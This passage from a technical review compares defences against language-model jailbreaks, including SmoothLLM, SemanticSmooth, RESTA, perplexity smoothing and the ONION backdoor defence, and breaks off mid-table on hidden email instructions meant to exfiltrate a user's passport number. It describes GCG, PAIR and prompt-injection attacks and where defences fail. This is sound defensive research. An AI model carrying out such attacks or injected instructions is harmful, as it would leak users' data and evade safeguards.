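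Exact wording is the hardest requirement to preserve. The poem's closing phrase has 49 characters, including spaces. With 5% swap noise, it would stay intact in roughly 8% of copies, and with 10% noise, in fewer than 1%. A model might reconstruct a familiar phrase from a damaged copy, but it would have to get every character right.

The noise that SmoothLLM adds to prompts makes it a poor fit for work that depends on exact instructions, such as filling in a form or producing output that another program will read. But the noise may have little noticeable effect on a general explanation of a well-known subject.

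### Stronger and newer models

GPT-3.5 lost the smallest share of its instruction-following score in both comparisons, which suggests that more capable models are better at reading damaged text. It still lost 19 points in one study and almost 30 in the other. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 are now old models, and the others tested are older or weaker, so these figures probably overstate how much a current frontier model would lose.

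Tests on newer models have so far covered small ones. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared defences on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the best choice depended on the model. For Qwen3.5-4B, SmoothLLM came last because it took about 825 seconds to respond. Erase-and-check did much better than in the earlier studies. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, it scored 86.1, compared with 86.7 without a defence.

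That test mainly detects unnecessary refusals, so it could easily miss the harm that SmoothLLM does by answering a damaged copy of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues link the group of defences that includes SmoothLLM to lower task accuracy, but hardly at all to refusals of safe prompts. They also found that SmoothLLM took the most resources to run of the defences they tested.

Better models won't remove the problem entirely. Typos and spacing changes lower the scores of even the largest models in *Brittlebench* by several points, and smoothing with 5% or 10% noise alters more of the text than most careless typing does.

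Some damage is also impossible to undo from the noisy copy alone. An eight-digit account number stays intact in about 66% of copies with 5% swap noise and about 43% with 10%. When the noise changes a digit, the new character is another digit about one time in eleven. The result still looks like an account number, so even the best model can't tell that it's wrong.

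## Ways to lower the cost of smoothing

SmoothLLM worsens responses to clean inputs because the user gets an answer to a noisy copy of the prompt. A developer can avoid this by taking a vote over the responses to the copies and then answering the original prompt, or reduce the harm by making copies that are easier for the model to interpret. Some versions of these fixes keep more than 90% of a model's instruction-following score, but most of them require more computation than SmoothLLM.

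### Answering the original prompt after the vote

The noisy copies are needed only to find out whether the model still complies once noise has disrupted a possible attack. Lin and colleagues therefore discard them after the vote:

1. Judge whether the model answered or refused each copy.
2. If it answered more than half of them, run it on the original prompt and return that response.
3. Otherwise, return one of the refusals at random.

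A harmless prompt that passes the vote gets the same kind of answer as it would from an undefended model. The rule requires one extra response, so a defence with ten copies generates 11 responses.

In their formula, Lin and colleagues use G for the original question, the same symbol they use elsewhere for a harmful request without its adversarial suffix. A real defence can't detect where a suffix begins, so it has to answer the whole prompt.

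Robey and colleagues had already tried a variant of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt, but their description of it doesn't fit their results. They raise the voting threshold from 1/2 to (N − 1)/N, so the vote is 1 only if all N responses count as jailbreaks. If the vote is 0, the variant returns the model's response to the original prompt.

Taken literally, this rule gives almost no protection. If noise breaks an attack in nine copies out of ten, the vote is 0, so the variant answers the original prompt with the attack intact. But in the reported tests, the variant cut GCG's attack success rate (ASR) from 58% to 0% on Vicuna and from 34% to 2% on GPT-3.5, about as well as ordinary SmoothLLM. The appendix repeats the rule, and so does *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the same experiment.

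Perhaps the description swaps the two outcomes, and the variant answers the original prompt only when no copy produces a refusal. That would explain the low ASR, but if each noisy copy of a harmless prompt had a 1% chance of producing an apology, using ten copies would block almost 10% of harmless prompts. But Robey and colleagues report that accuracy on instruction following matched that of the undefended model at every noise level.

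The literal rule would explain that result better. With a judge that looks for forbidden content, harmless responses never count as jailbreaks, so the variant would always answer the original prompt. Neither reading explains both results well, so the reported lack of a performance drop on clean inputs is weak evidence. The idea is sound, but Lin and colleagues' rule is a better guide to implementing it.

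Answering the original prompt also makes some of the judge's mistakes more dangerous. A judge that searches for refusal phrases can misclassify a confused reply to a very noisy copy as an answer. If such mistakes decide the vote, SmoothLLM's usual rule gives the attacker one of those useless replies, whereas the new rule gives a response to the undamaged attack. The noise therefore has to be light enough for the model to read the copies, or the judge has to recognise confused replies.

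### Rewriting the prompt instead of adding noise

SemanticSmooth, the defence in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaces random characters with rewrites that are meant to keep the prompt's meaning. It has seven transformations:

- SpellCheck corrects spelling and grammar.
- VerbTense puts every verb into the past tense.
- Synonym replaces nouns and verbs with similar words.
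- Translate puts the prompt into French and asks for an answer in English.
- Summarize shortens the prompt.
- Paraphrase rewrites each sentence in other words.
- Format rearranges the prompt under headings such as "Task" and "Requirement".

The protected model itself rewrites the prompt, following a written instruction for each transformation. It generates text partly at random, so repeated rewrites differ. The defence makes ten rewritten copies, takes a majority vote as SmoothLLM does, and returns the response to one of the copies.

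Rewriting a prompt breaks a GCG suffix because it changes the exact tokens the suffix depends on. In one example, SpellCheck turned gibberish into a request to consider "a proxy, LENGTH, dice, and quip formats". Summarize can also weaken a fluent attack by removing the story that disguises a harmful request.

No single transformation suits every prompt. On Vicuna-13B, SpellCheck lowered the instruction-following score only from 46.8 to 42.9 but let through 52% of the fluent attacks from PAIR. Summarize let through only 28% of these attacks but lowered the score to 29.1.

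SemanticSmooth therefore trains a small network, called a policy, to choose a transformation for each prompt. The policy reads the prompt and gives each of the seven transformations a probability. Training maximises the sum of two averages:

E[ −JUDGE(F(T(x′))) ] + E[ CORRECT(F(T(x))) ]

Here F is the chat model, x′ is an attacked prompt, x is a harmless prompt, and T is a transformation drawn from the policy's probabilities. JUDGE is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses. CORRECT is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each training step uses one rewritten copy of the prompt, because running the full vote at every step would be slow.

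The scores above give a rough idea of what the policy can gain. Always using SpellCheck would score −0.04 on PAIR attacks and −0.14 on harmless prompts, a total of −0.18. Always using Summarize would score 0.44 and −0.42, a total of 0.02. Summarizing the attacks and spell-checking the harmless prompts would score a total of 0.30, but the policy would have to learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

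The trained policy did roughly that. It favoured SpellCheck and VerbTense for harmless prompts, and Summarize and Format for attacks. The 2024 preprint gives these instruction-following scores:

| Model | No defence | Random choice of transformation | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8 | 30.7 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7 | 21.9 | 31.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8 | 48.4 | 58.7 |

Most of the improvement over SmoothLLM comes from the policy that chooses the transformations. Choosing them at random lowered Vicuna's score by about a third and Llama 2's by about half.

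The policy had an advantage, though, because the team tested it on new prompts of the same kinds it was trained on. Its training data consisted of 50 harmless prompts from the same instruction-following benchmark and 50 attack prompts each from GCG and PAIR. On AlpacaEval, which was not in the training data, Vicuna still scored 84.4, down from 86.9, and Llama 2 scored 81.9, down from 90.4. The policy can therefore handle at least some unfamiliar prompts, although AlpacaEval is the less demanding test.

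Llama 2 lost 30% of its instruction-following score even with SemanticSmooth's learned policy. SpellCheck alone reduced the score to 29.7, although it should barely change a correctly spelled prompt, so Llama 2 was probably rewriting prompts badly. It needed separate instructions because it sometimes copied its whole input, including the surrounding code, instead of rewriting the prompt. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 lost only 16% with the learned policy, so the details of the set-up matter a lot.

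### How a rewrite loses a requirement

The prompt for a poem about missing classes, which required section labels and an exact closing phrase, also went through all seven transformations. SpellCheck and VerbTense left both requirements intact, and Vicuna met them. Synonym changed the closing phrase to "Can I reclaim the funds expended on the classes I have missed?", and Vicuna ended its poem with that sentence instead of the original. Format and Summarize kept the phrase but dropped the section labels, so Vicuna's poems lacked them too.

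Light noise might have preserved some of this wording. At a rate of 5%, swap noise leaves a seven-letter label such as "SECTION" intact in about 70% of copies. It damages the longer closing phrase in most copies, but usually in only two or three places, so the model still has much of the original text.

A rewrite can replace a whole phrase without leaving any sign of the change. If "back" becomes "zac6", a model can detect the error and may recover the original word, but if a rewrite produces "reclaim the funds", the text contains no evidence that the user wrote anything else.

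Rewriting errors are also more likely to recur across copies than errors from random noise. Random noise changes different characters in each copy, so a word damaged in one may be intact in the next. A model asked for a brief summary is likely to leave out the same detail every time, and making more copies won't restore it.

These losses matter most for quotations, code and required formats, where a synonym isn't good enough. They would do much less harm if SemanticSmooth used the rewritten copies only for the vote and then answered the original prompt.

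### Adding noise and then repairing it

Lin and colleagues' own defence, disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, first disrupts each copy of the prompt by altering characters or by inserting, deleting or replacing words. The model then rewrites each disrupted copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven transformations. After the vote, the defence answers the original prompt or returns a refusal.

Each kind of noise works better against a different attack. With ten copies and 10% noise, changing characters reduced GCG's attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to between 3% and 10%, while changing words reduced it to between 17% and 26%. Against PAIR, changing words left an ASR of 50% to 60%, compared with 72% to 78% for changing characters. The defence picks the kind of noise at random because the defender can't know which attack is coming.

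The repair step could restore the attack along with the request. Lin and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the noise changes a few words, while the repair step rewrites the whole prompt. Their results support this, at least for GCG. On Qwen2.5-7B, noise alone reduced GCG's attack success rate from 19.4% to 10.3%, and adding the repair step reduced it to 1.0%.

The defence also kept more of the models' instruction-following scores than SemanticSmooth did:

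| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 25.2 | 21.3 | 42.5 | 52.2 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 35.4 | 30.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, random choice | 30.5 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, learned policy | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 |

If the model answers accepted prompts in their original form, the defence can lower accuracy only by refusing harmless prompts, apart from chance differences between runs. Qwen2.5's loss of 3.6 points with the learned policy would then mean that the defence refused at least 3.6% of the prompts. It would have refused about 6% if it was equally likely to refuse prompts that Qwen2.5 would have answered correctly and prompts it would have answered incorrectly.

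The larger losses are harder to explain this way. With a random choice of transformation, Qwen2.5 lost 9.2 points, which would imply that the defence refused about 15% of the prompts. The defence refuses a prompt only if at least five of its ten copies are refused. If all the prompts were alike, each copy would need a 30% chance of being refused. This seems high for requests such as poems and letters, though the refusals could be concentrated in a few prompts.

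Another possibility is that some of the scores come from answers to the repaired copies. Lin and colleagues' example of a harmless prompt asks for a letter in lower case, and they mark Vicuna's answer to the repaired copy as correct. Under their stated rule, the user would never see that answer. Damage from rewriting would also explain why the choice of transformation affects accuracy so much. The number of harmless prompts the defence refused would settle the question, but they don't report it. If the scores come from repaired copies, following the stated rule could give better clean accuracy than the table suggests.

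The extra step is slow. With ten copies, the defence took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single-copy baseline. An elevenfold increase would be expensive for a busy service, though Lin and colleagues don't consider the overhead significant. With two copies, the defence took 1.6 seconds and still kept GCG's ASR at 1% or less on Llama 2, but a single mistaken refusal would then block a harmless prompt.

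### Adding noise inside the model

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to these numbers rather than to the text. A small change to an embedding can keep most of the token's meaning, whereas changing one character can turn a word into a different word or nonsense.

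Their defence, RESTA, combines the copies while the model is still writing:

1. Convert the prompt to embeddings and make ten copies, adding fresh noise to the user's part of each.
2. Predict the next token of the response from each copy.
3. Choose the token with the most votes. Add it to the response and, without noise, to all ten copies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the response has 20 tokens.
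5. Discard the noisy copies and let the model finish the response from the original prompt and those 20 tokens.

RESTA can stop smoothing after 20 tokens because the opening of a response usually determines the rest. A response that begins "Sure, here is" tends to continue with the forbidden content, while one that begins with an apology tends to remain a refusal. RESTA chooses between these openings by voting on each token, so it needs no judge.

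Hase and colleagues tested several kinds of noise. The simplest adds an independent random number to each number in the embedding. Another changes only the embedding's length and keeps its direction, which may carry much of the meaning:

noisy embedding = e + z × e/‖e‖

Here e is the original embedding, ‖e‖ is its length, and z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With this second kind of noise, Vicuna-13B had the following results:

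| Defence | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | AlpacaEval | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swap noise | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50.0% | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | – | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3 | 27.5 |

(A dash means that the summary of results gives no figure for that setting.)

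At σ = 0.8, RESTA stopped GCG nearly as well as SmoothLLM and kept 94% of the AlpacaEval score, but only 67% of the instruction-following score. A likely cause is the noise RESTA adds while the model writes the first 20 tokens. If the user asked for lower case and the model begins with a capital letter, the response has already failed, even though the model writes the rest from the clean prompt.

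Much of the benefit comes from adding noise to the embeddings. When Hase and colleagues kept the token-by-token vote but replaced the embedding noise with character noise, the instruction-following score was also 31.4, but 44% of GCG attacks succeeded.

However, RESTA's best results come from different settings. At σ = 0.4, Vicuna kept most of its instruction-following score, but half of the PAIR attacks still worked. At σ = 1.0, which gave the best protection against both GCG and PAIR, instruction following was only slightly better than with SmoothLLM. Hase and colleagues also chose other kinds of noise for a third attack, which finds suffixes by random search. A developer has to choose one setting before knowing which attack they will face.

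RESTA's main advantage is speed. For a response of 400 tokens, it makes ten predictions for each of the first 20 tokens and one for each of the other 380, or 580 in total. SmoothLLM with ten copies would make 4,000. RESTA still has to process the prompt 11 times. It also needs access to the model's embeddings, so a company that uses someone else's model through an ordinary text interface can't add it.

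The same shortcut might reduce the computation needed to answer the original prompt. The vote requires only enough of each response to tell whether the model is refusing, so a defence could generate ten short openings and one full answer. These studies didn't test that combination, and the defence would miss refusals that come later in a response.

### Comparing the repairs

The next table compares the repairs on versions of Vicuna. The results for SemanticSmooth and disrupt-and-rectify come from Lin and colleagues' tests with learned policies. The figures in the last column are based on ten copies and exclude any calls to a judge.

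| Repair | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | Instruction-following score kept | Work for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM variant that answers the original | 58% → 0% | 82% → 43% | All, according to its developers | 11 responses |
| SemanticSmooth | 95% → 2% | 98% → 22% | 93% | 10 rewrites and 10 responses |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 95% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 96% | 10 rewrites and 11 responses |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 94% → 2% | 84% → 30% | 59% | 10 openings of 20 tokens and 1 full response |

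The studies used different attack prompts and versions of Vicuna, so small differences between rows mean little. SemanticSmooth and disrupt-and-rectify are easier to compare because Lin and colleagues ran both, although one is their own method. Their accuracy differs by only 1.3 points on Vicuna with learned policies, but by 5.3 points when both choose transformations at random.

Developers whose users send unusual prompts may see a larger loss than the table shows. If a policy doesn't recognise a prompt as harmless, it may choose a drastic rewrite, and the result could be closer to that of the random versions. Without a policy, SemanticSmooth kept only 66% of Vicuna's score, and disrupt-and-rectify kept 80%.

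The learned policies remained fairly effective when PAIR searched for prompts against the defended model itself. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's attack success rate rose from 22% to 28% against SemanticSmooth and from 20% to 22% against disrupt-and-rectify. Against SmoothLLM, it rose from 52% to 60%.

A developer worried only about GCG suffixes would find it hard to justify even the best of these repairs. In Hase and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter detected every GCG prompt, rejected fewer than 1% of benign ones, and generated no extra responses. The case for running ten copies of each prompt therefore depends on attacks that the filter misses, such as PAIR, and at least a fifth of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna still succeeded against each repair in the table.

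## Perplexity smoothing: rewriting a prompt until it reads as more probable

Perplexity smoothing replaces words in an improbable prompt with substitutes that lower its perplexity, then gives the model the edited version, whereas a perplexity filter would block the prompt. The edits are meant to undo an attacker's changes or a user's typing errors. The name comes from randomised smoothing, but this method doesn't add random noise or take a vote over several copies of the prompt. The model generates only one response, which limits the compute needed.

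### Deleting the words that don't fit

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an early defence of this kind, deleted words instead of replacing them. It was designed to protect text classifiers against backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the classifier works normally until a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", appears in the input. The classifier then gives the answer the attacker chose.

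ONION computes the GPT-2 perplexity of a sentence, p₀, and then computes it again with each word deleted in turn. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. A stray "cf" in a film review scores high because the sentence reads much better without it.

Across three datasets, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. *RAP* (2021) confirmed that ONION works reasonably well against rare-word triggers but found that it fails when the trigger is a natural sentence, which hardly changes the perplexity.

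Most of the non-trigger words that ONION deleted were rare. It removed "soccer", which scored 86.90, from "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting". In another sentence the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, so no threshold could have removed "mb" and kept "soccer".

Qi and colleagues concluded that such mistaken deletions barely affect accuracy, but their figures suggest some effect. They report that the classifier got 90% of clean film-review sentences right when ONION deleted nothing, and their data imply about 82% when it deleted at least one word. (The 90% is probably a misprint for 93%, because otherwise the breakdown doesn't match the reported total.) Sentences with rare words may be harder to classify anyway, so the deletions need not explain the whole gap. The average loss stayed small because ONION left 71% of the clean sentences unchanged.

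ONION's threshold controls the trade-off between lowering the attack success rate (ASR) and preserving clean accuracy. On the film reviews, a threshold tuned to protect clean accuracy lowered the ASR by an average of 44 points and clean accuracy by 1.4. With a threshold of zero, ONION deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity at all, and this lowered the ASR by 58 points and clean accuracy by 2.1.

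### Replacing words in a classifier's input

Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, also defended text classifiers, but against misspellings and word swaps. They first checked that such attacks raise perplexity, using 20,981 attacked texts from five attack methods. For short film-review sentences, the average GPT-2 perplexity rose from 300–350 to about 730–1,150, depending on the attack and the classifier.

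Their defence, UMPS, handles the two kinds of damage separately:

1. For misspellings, it replaces each word that is missing from its vocabulary with a gap. RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in text, proposes eight words, and UMPS picks the one closest in spelling to the word it removed.
2. For word swaps, it finds the tenth of the words that most influence the classifier. It looks up their synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, and picks the synonym that gives the sentence the lowest perplexity.

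The attacks had reduced the accuracy of one classifier, BERT, from 90.1% to between 25% and 34% on these sentences. UMPS raised it to between 80% and 83%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0.5 points in that test, and by up to 3.3 points with other classifiers and longer reviews.

Perplexity had a limited role in this success. UMPS used spelling to repair "flim", so it chose "film" over "video" and "movie", and in the second step it considered only synonyms. It still changed some words unnecessarily, such as "creative" to "innovative", but Ge and colleagues accept this because they want the right label rather than the original text. Such changes might do more harm in an instruction, which may name the task only once, than in a review, which usually contains plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion.

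### Why lower perplexity might help an instruction

There was also reason to expect smoothing to improve results on instructions. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) compared roughly 100 or more wordings of the same instruction for each of several tasks. Wordings with lower perplexity tended to work better, perhaps because the model had seen more text like them in training. Choosing low-perplexity wordings raised accuracy by about two points on average.

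The correlation between perplexity and accuracy varied a lot between tasks. With OPT 175B, a large open model, it was strong for sorting news articles (−0.77), but it was −0.04 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and +0.14 for judging whether a film review is favourable. With Bloom, a second large model, the correlations for those last two tasks were −0.25 and −0.08.

Gonen and colleagues also compared only sensible descriptions of the task. Among these, low perplexity may well indicate good wording. But an edit that lowers an instruction's perplexity won't necessarily improve it, because the edit could produce a fluent description of a different task.

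### The version tested in 2025

Agrawal and colleagues applied perplexity smoothing to instructions that an attack had already damaged. Their method works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how the GPT-2 perplexity changes. Rank the words by this change, leaving out the class labels and common function words such as "the".
2. Replace the top-ranked word with a gap, and have DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of RoBERTa, propose five words to fill it.
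3. Compute the perplexity of each resulting instruction and keep the five lowest. After the first word there are only five, so all of them survive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next-ranked word, starting from each version kept. This produces up to 25 versions, of which five survive.
5. Stop after ten words at most, and use the version with the lowest perplexity.

Keeping several versions at each step is called beam search. A word that looks second best at first can still end up in the final prompt if it fits better with later choices. Ten words require about 230 perplexity calculations, plus those for the ranking. This takes little compute with a model as small as GPT-2, and a company that uses the same instruction for thousands of reviews would need to do it only once.

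The published description, unlike ONION's, includes no threshold for leaving a word alone, and a substitute doesn't have to resemble the word it replaces. Ten words is also a lot for instructions this short. For example, the instruction "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'" has only about five words besides the labels and function words, so the method looks for a substitute for all of them.

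### What happened to accuracy

The test used two open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and the older Flan-T5 Large, on three tasks with two possible answers each:

- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.
- QNLI asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question.
- SST-2 asks whether a piece of a film review is positive or negative.

Each task had six instructions. Three only stated the task, and three gave the model a role, such as a grammar-checking tool. The search for damaging edits left the labels and function words unchanged. One attack, DeepWordBug, changed characters, turning the instruction above into "Evaluane the sentiment" and "clahsify it". The other, TextFooler, swapped words for similar ones, so the same instruction began "Estimating the emotion".

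Agrawal and colleagues compared perplexity smoothing with several other repairs. In self-denoising, the model rewrites the damaged instruction itself. Ensembling generates five such rewrites and takes a majority vote on the answers. Representation alignment trains the model to process a damaged instruction as it would the clean one. The table gives the Performance Drop Rate (PDR), where lower is better, and the accuracy on clean instructions.

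| Method | PDR, word swaps | PDR, character edits | Average change in PDR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | – | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | 16.3% worse | 79.3% |
| Ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% better | 80.0% |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% better | 79.8% |
| Self-denoising | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% better | 80.0% |
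| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% better | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% better | 79.1% |

Perplexity smoothing was the only method that made the PDR worse, and it did so for both models, all three tasks and both kinds of attack. The PDR rose most on the film-review task, from 0.134 to 0.172.

The method mainly harmed accuracy on perturbed instructions, the inputs it was supposed to repair. Rough estimates from the PDR and clean accuracy show a fall from about 66% to 65% under word swaps and from about 74% to 71% under character edits.

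Smoothing lowered accuracy on clean instructions by 0.8 percentage points, and the fine-tuned version of self-denoising lowered it slightly more. Agrawal and colleagues call these differences negligible and say that none of the methods changes a clean instruction substantially. But the 0.8 is an average over 36 combinations of model, task and instruction, and a 29-point loss on one combination with no change in the other 35 would give the same average.

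### How a probable word can be the wrong one

The PDR rose by 43% on character edits but by only 5% on word swaps. This is surprising because character edits should be easy to fix. A misspelling raises perplexity sharply, so the method should find it quickly, and the correct spelling would lower the perplexity again.

This is probably because the gap hides the misspelling. A reader can recover the intended word from "clahsify", and so can most language models. DistilRoBERTa's input has only a gap where the word was, so it has to predict the word from its neighbours.

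Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages with the instruction "Decide whether this message reports a rash. Answer 'yes' or 'no'." A typing error turns "rash" into "rahs". The rest of the instruction has 15 tokens with an average of 3 nats each, and for simplicity these stay the same whatever fills the gap:

| Word in the gap | Tokens | Nats for the word | Perplexity of the instruction |
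|---|---|---|---|
| rahs | 2 | 16 | about 36 |
| rash | 1 | 7 | about 26 |
| problem | 1 | 2 | about 19 |

Correcting "rahs" to "rash" lowers the perplexity, as the method assumes. But replacing the word with "problem" lowers it further, because messages mention problems far more often than rashes. The method therefore produces a fluent instruction to look for any problem, and the model answers "yes" to a message from a patient who can't open the clinic's website. The model would probably have read "rahs" as "rash" without the defence.

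Beam search doesn't prevent this. The version with "rash" may stay in the beam for several rounds, but the method finally picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity. And if "rash" isn't among DistilRoBERTa's five proposals, the method can't restore it.

The same thing can happen without a typing error. "Rash" is the rarest word in the clean instruction and defines the task, so a method that looks for improbable words is likely to pick it out. The published loss on clean inputs may be small because the instructions tested are hard to ruin. The method can't alter the labels, and a model told to choose between "positive" and "negative" for a film review can infer the task from those words. The labels in the clinic's instruction are "yes" and "no", so a model can't infer from them that the task is about rashes.

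This account of the failure is an inference, because Agrawal and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy but don't show the rewritten instructions or report how far the perplexity fell. They did find that attacked instructions further in meaning from the original tended to cause larger drops, with a correlation between similarity and PDR of −0.70 for character edits and −0.55 for word swaps. That makes it plausible that a repair which changes the meaning also lowers accuracy, but it isn't a test of what the repair did.

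*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) describes a defence that hides random words and has the language model fill them in. This worked well when few words were hidden, but when many were, the model's guesses could change the meaning of the sentence, and leaving the words out worked better.

### When something else protects the meaning

Rewriting towards lower perplexity doesn't always fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, got gains from it, including on damaged instructions. Their method, MonoPara, writes a new instruction one token at a time, choosing the token x with the highest value of

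α × log P(x | new text so far) + (1 − α) × log P(x | request to paraphrase, original instruction, new text so far)

The first term favours text to which the model assigns high probability, which keeps perplexity low. The second depends on the original instruction, so it favours a faithful paraphrase. The weight α, normally 0.5, sets the balance between them.

On seven classification tasks with undamaged instructions, MonoPara raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points for Mistral-7B and 1.9 for Starling-7B. Paraphrasing without the perplexity term mostly made results worse, so the preference for probable text helped. On damaged instructions, Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 10% with a third model, Alpaca. Those tests included two of the three tasks and both attacks that Agrawal and colleagues used.

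If α is too high, MonoPara can replace the original task with a different one. In one example, the damaged instruction asked the model to label an excerpt as positive or negative, ended in a string of random characters, and had a perplexity of 78. With a low α, MonoPara removed the string and produced a clear instruction with a perplexity of 25. A higher α gave another good instruction, with a perplexity of 16. At the highest setting, the perplexity fell to 4.5, but the new instruction began "Determine the remainder when 101 is divided by 10".

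The most probable instruction in that example had nothing to do with the task, which makes it the clearest published illustration of the problem. It is only one example, though, and the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their opposite results. MonoPara rewrites the whole instruction and uses the protected model to estimate probability, whereas Agrawal and colleagues replaced single words and used GPT-2. Still, both MonoPara and UMPS tie each change to the original wording, while the perplexity smoothing tested in 2025 does so only through the surrounding words.

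Even MonoPara reduced accuracy in some cases, such as Starling-7B's on sorting news articles, which fell from 88.4% to 85.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that lowering perplexity may be less useful where precise wording matters.

### Asking the model to repair the instruction

Self-denoising asks the model to repair its own input, without a perplexity target. The idea came from randomised smoothing. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) had the model fill in randomly hidden words before classifying a text. Agrawal and colleagues dropped the random hiding. They tell the model that an attack may have altered a sentence, ask for the original, and list the words it must not change. They include three examples of damaged instructions and their repairs, taken from a different task.

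The model therefore has "clahsify" in its input when it generates the correction. A swapped word leaves fewer clues to the original than a misspelling does, which fits the finding that self-denoising removed about four-fifths of the drop from character edits but only a quarter of the drop from word swaps.

Repeating the request until the text stopped changing, up to five times, helped slightly overall. Fine-tuning helped much more against word swaps but made results on character edits worse. The 2,882 pairs of clean and damaged texts used for fine-tuning included some made with the same two attack tools as the test, so the gain might be smaller against an unfamiliar attack.

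A later test on programming tasks was much less favourable. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated self-denoising with three models, three sets of programming problems and three kinds of damage: character edits, word changes and rewritten paragraphs. It raised the share of problems solved in 15 of the 27 combinations, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in three. The average change was close to zero, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, lost about one point.

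A stronger rewriter didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues had a 480-billion-parameter model repair the prompts, performance on rewritten paragraphs fell by an average of 12.6 points. They were comparing these repairs with their own method, but programming problems also contain many exact requirements, and they note that a repair can change one.

The paper's own method discards any repair that changes the length of the prompt by more than half. This catches a rewrite that drops a paragraph, but wouldn't catch one that replaced "ascending" with "descending".

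### How far the 2025 result reaches

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that perplexity smoothing is "completely ineffective" at reducing the PDR. That is fair for the one setting they report (ten words, five proposals and five versions kept). Replacing fewer words, or keeping the original unless the perplexity fell by a large amount, might do less damage.

The comparison with self-denoising was also uneven, because self-denoising used Llama 3 8B, which generates far better text than GPT-2 or DistilRoBERTa and was given examples. Using a better model to propose substitutes might therefore narrow the gap, but selecting them only for low perplexity would still favour "problem" over "rash".

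Both models in the test are small by current standards, and newer ones may need less help with spelling. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) describes ordinary typos as leaving a model's response essentially unchanged, although *Brittlebench* still found some loss. Repairing damaged text helps less when a model already copes well with it, but the repair can still introduce a wrong substitute.

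The clean loss may not stay small on ordinary prompts. The test covered 18 tidy instructions with a known list of labels that the method could not change. An open-ended request to a chatbot has no such list to protect its most important words. Agrawal and colleagues also left the film reviews and other inputs unedited, so their result doesn't show how smoothing would affect such text.

They also didn't test jailbreaks. Replacing words could break a GCG suffix, as the rewrites in SemanticSmooth do. But if the method can replace only ten words, it might leave part of a long suffix in place, and it could use some of those replacements on the harmless part of the prompt.

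## How filters and smoothing fare against fluent attacks

When Alon and Kamfonas tested their length-aware perplexity classifier in 2023, it caught nearly every prompt with a GCG suffix but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. The jailbreaks came from a public collection of prompts said to defeat GPT-4's safety training.

The classifier missed all 23 jailbreaks, even though its training data included others from the same collection. It missed them because they resemble ordinary prompts in length and perplexity, its only two inputs. The sample is small, but a classifier that caught 12% of such jailbreaks would miss all 23 only about one time in twenty.

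Perplexity filters protect a model only against attacks that read oddly, and smoothing only against attacks that stop working after small edits. A fluent attack reads like ordinary language and may keep working when a few words or characters change.

### Hidden instructions in emails

Shi and colleagues tested their email filter for Gemini on hidden instructions that told the model to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Beam search produced gibberish instructions, and two other automated methods, Actor Critic and TAP, produced instructions in ordinary language. The filter's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of benign emails. For each method, the table gives the success rate of its best instruction without a defence and the share of all its instructions that the filter caught.

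| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash, success undefended | Gemini 1.5 Flash, caught | Gemini 1.5 Pro, success undefended | Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
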